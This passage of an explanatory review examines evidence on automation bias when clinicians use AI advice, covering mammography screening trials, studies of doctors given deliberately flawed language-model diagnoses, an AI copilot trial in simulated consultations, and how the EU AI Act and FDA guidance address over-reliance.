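In breast screening, deep-learning software has done better than its predecessors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises the MASAI trial, which randomised nearly 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or to the standard two readers. Readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). This last result matters most for omission errors, because cancers that readers overlooked after the software failed to mark them would often have appeared between rounds.

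None of the American evaluations of older software found a reliable gain in sensitivity. In the MASAI trial, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was identical. Readers may still have relied too much on the software at times, but any resulting losses were smaller than the gains. This result comes from one national programme with one way of using AI.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, gives a view of how radiologists responded to individual flags. The software acted as an independent third reader beside two radiologists for about 55,000 women. DOTmed reports the share of flagged women whom the radiologists finally recalled:

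| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled |
|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% |

Radiologists evidently gave the software's opinion less weight than a colleague's. Whether they should have depends on how many women in each row had cancer. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports concerns that radiologists agree too readily with the software's mistaken flags and not readily enough with its correct ones.

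A 2026 laboratory study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, compared wrong opinions from a machine with wrong opinions from a person, which hardly any of the older experiments had done. Four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms that either a commercial AI system or another radiologist had already read. The researchers randomized whether the first reader was the AI or a radiologist, and whether the second reader knew which it was. The second readers' odds of overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to the first opinion, and a colleague might mislead a reader more than a computer does.

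Clinicians also make fewer changes when software advises them in the ordinary way. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten Romanian radiology residents read mammograms alone, then reassessed them four weeks later with a commercial AI system. The residents changed their category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%) and moved somewhat closer to expert opinion on average. They could see their earlier answers while reassessing, which must have discouraged changes. The study also had no second reading without AI, and the residents would probably have made some of the 216 changes without it.

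All these comparisons are based on the assumption that unaided skill is fixed, but it may decline as doctors use the software. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so other changes in the clinics or the patients could be responsible. If unaided skill did decline, a future experiment could find little harm from wrong advice only because its unaided readers had become worse.

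### Advice written by language models

Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can write fluent prose, differ from an ECG printout in ways that should affect automation bias. They can propose several diagnoses, give reasons and answer questions. A doctor would have to check the reasons too, and a wrong answer can be as well written as a right one.

The first randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis with such a model found that doctors under-used it. According to Sánchez, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors with conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with GPT-4 would have done better to copy its answers, just as Goodacre's junior doctors would have done better to copy their ECG reports.

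In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how wrong advice from ChatGPT affects doctors' diagnoses. They randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed about 20 hours of training in how to use AI and evaluate its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. One group received advice without errors, while the other received advice in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Doctors averaged 73.3% with the flawed advice and 84.9% with the sound advice. If the planted errors affected only those three cases, average scores on them were about 23 points lower.

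van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, presents a randomised trial of this kind as a clear demonstration of automation bias. Sánchez is more careful and counts the evidence of harm as coming from small or limited studies. The caution is right, because this trial has the same gap as the Cologne experiment. Its control group had correct advice, so the 23 points combine the harm of wrong advice with the help of good advice. The trial shows more firmly that 20 hours of training did not stop doctors from following planted errors, though without an untrained group it can't show whether the training reduced the problem.

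Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, used a setting closer to a real consultation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In some consultations, chosen at random, an assistant listened in and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to carry out. In the rest, doctors had neither the assistant nor any reference material. Doctors named the right diagnosis among up to three answers in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after statistical adjustment.

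The researchers also ran the assistant in the background of the unassisted consultations, hidden from the doctor, so they could count how often doctors reached its wrong diagnosis independently. Doctors did so in 38.8% of the unassisted consultations in which the assistant was wrong, and agreed with the wrong diagnosis in 55.8% when they could see it. About 70% of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway, and the 17-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

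The rate of accidental agreement may have been high because the assistant knew only what the doctor had learned from the patient. If the doctor asked the wrong questions, both had the same misleading information. In Tsai's ECG trial, seeing the wrong text roughly doubled agreement with it, but the study of the assistant, with 13 doctors, is too small to show that language models mislead people less than printouts did.

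At least one author lists an affiliation with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant and provided the licence for the study. Three independent doctors judged the answers without knowing which consultations had used the assistant, and the researchers published their data and code, which limits bias in the analysis. The comparison still favoured the product, because doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, though they could in a real surgery, and the researchers had picked cases for their difficulty. The simulated patients and the assistant both ran on versions of GPT-4o, so the assistant may have interpreted these patients more accurately than it would real people.

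Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, recruited 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, through a paid online panel. Each clinician read 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model, and accepted or rejected each recommendation. Eleven recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones.

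No participant answered a case without advice, so it is unclear how much of the 50% was due to automation bias and how much to lack of knowledge. Nurses don't usually make these diagnoses, and the researchers did not verify anyone's qualifications. After every case, participants found out whether the recommendation had been right, and they lost points for a bad decision. The advice was wrong more than half the time, yet their trust fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale over the session. Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones on average but still accepted half of the wrong ones, so surveying hospital staff about trust would reveal little about what advice they accept.

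### Rules that name automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on a system's output, a tendency the article calls automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it. Many diagnostic programs count as high-risk because they are medical devices that already need outside approval.

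The duty is not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

On the evidence so far, making people aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, since neither the warning to Lyell's students nor the training of the doctors in Pakistan prevented the errors. A company could also meet the Act's awareness requirement with a paragraph in the manual. The Act's requirement that people can interpret and override the output may prove more useful, if regulators take it to mean that checking must be practical in the time a clinician has. Romeo and Conti report the view that the Act does not adequately address automation bias when a person and an AI system decide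 together.

In the United States, the FDA addressed automation bias in its 2022 guidance on which clinical decision support software it regulates as a medical device. By law, some software is exempt if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA argued that people are more likely to over-rely on software that gives a single answer than on software that lists options, and that urgency makes this worse because there is no time to consider anything else. Software that gave a single answer or supported urgent decisions was therefore more likely to need FDA review.

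The agency relaxed the first point in a revised version issued in January 2026. It does not intend to enforce the device requirements on software that offers one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The direct evidence for preferring a list is weak, because the lists in the Brno experiment always contained the right answer.
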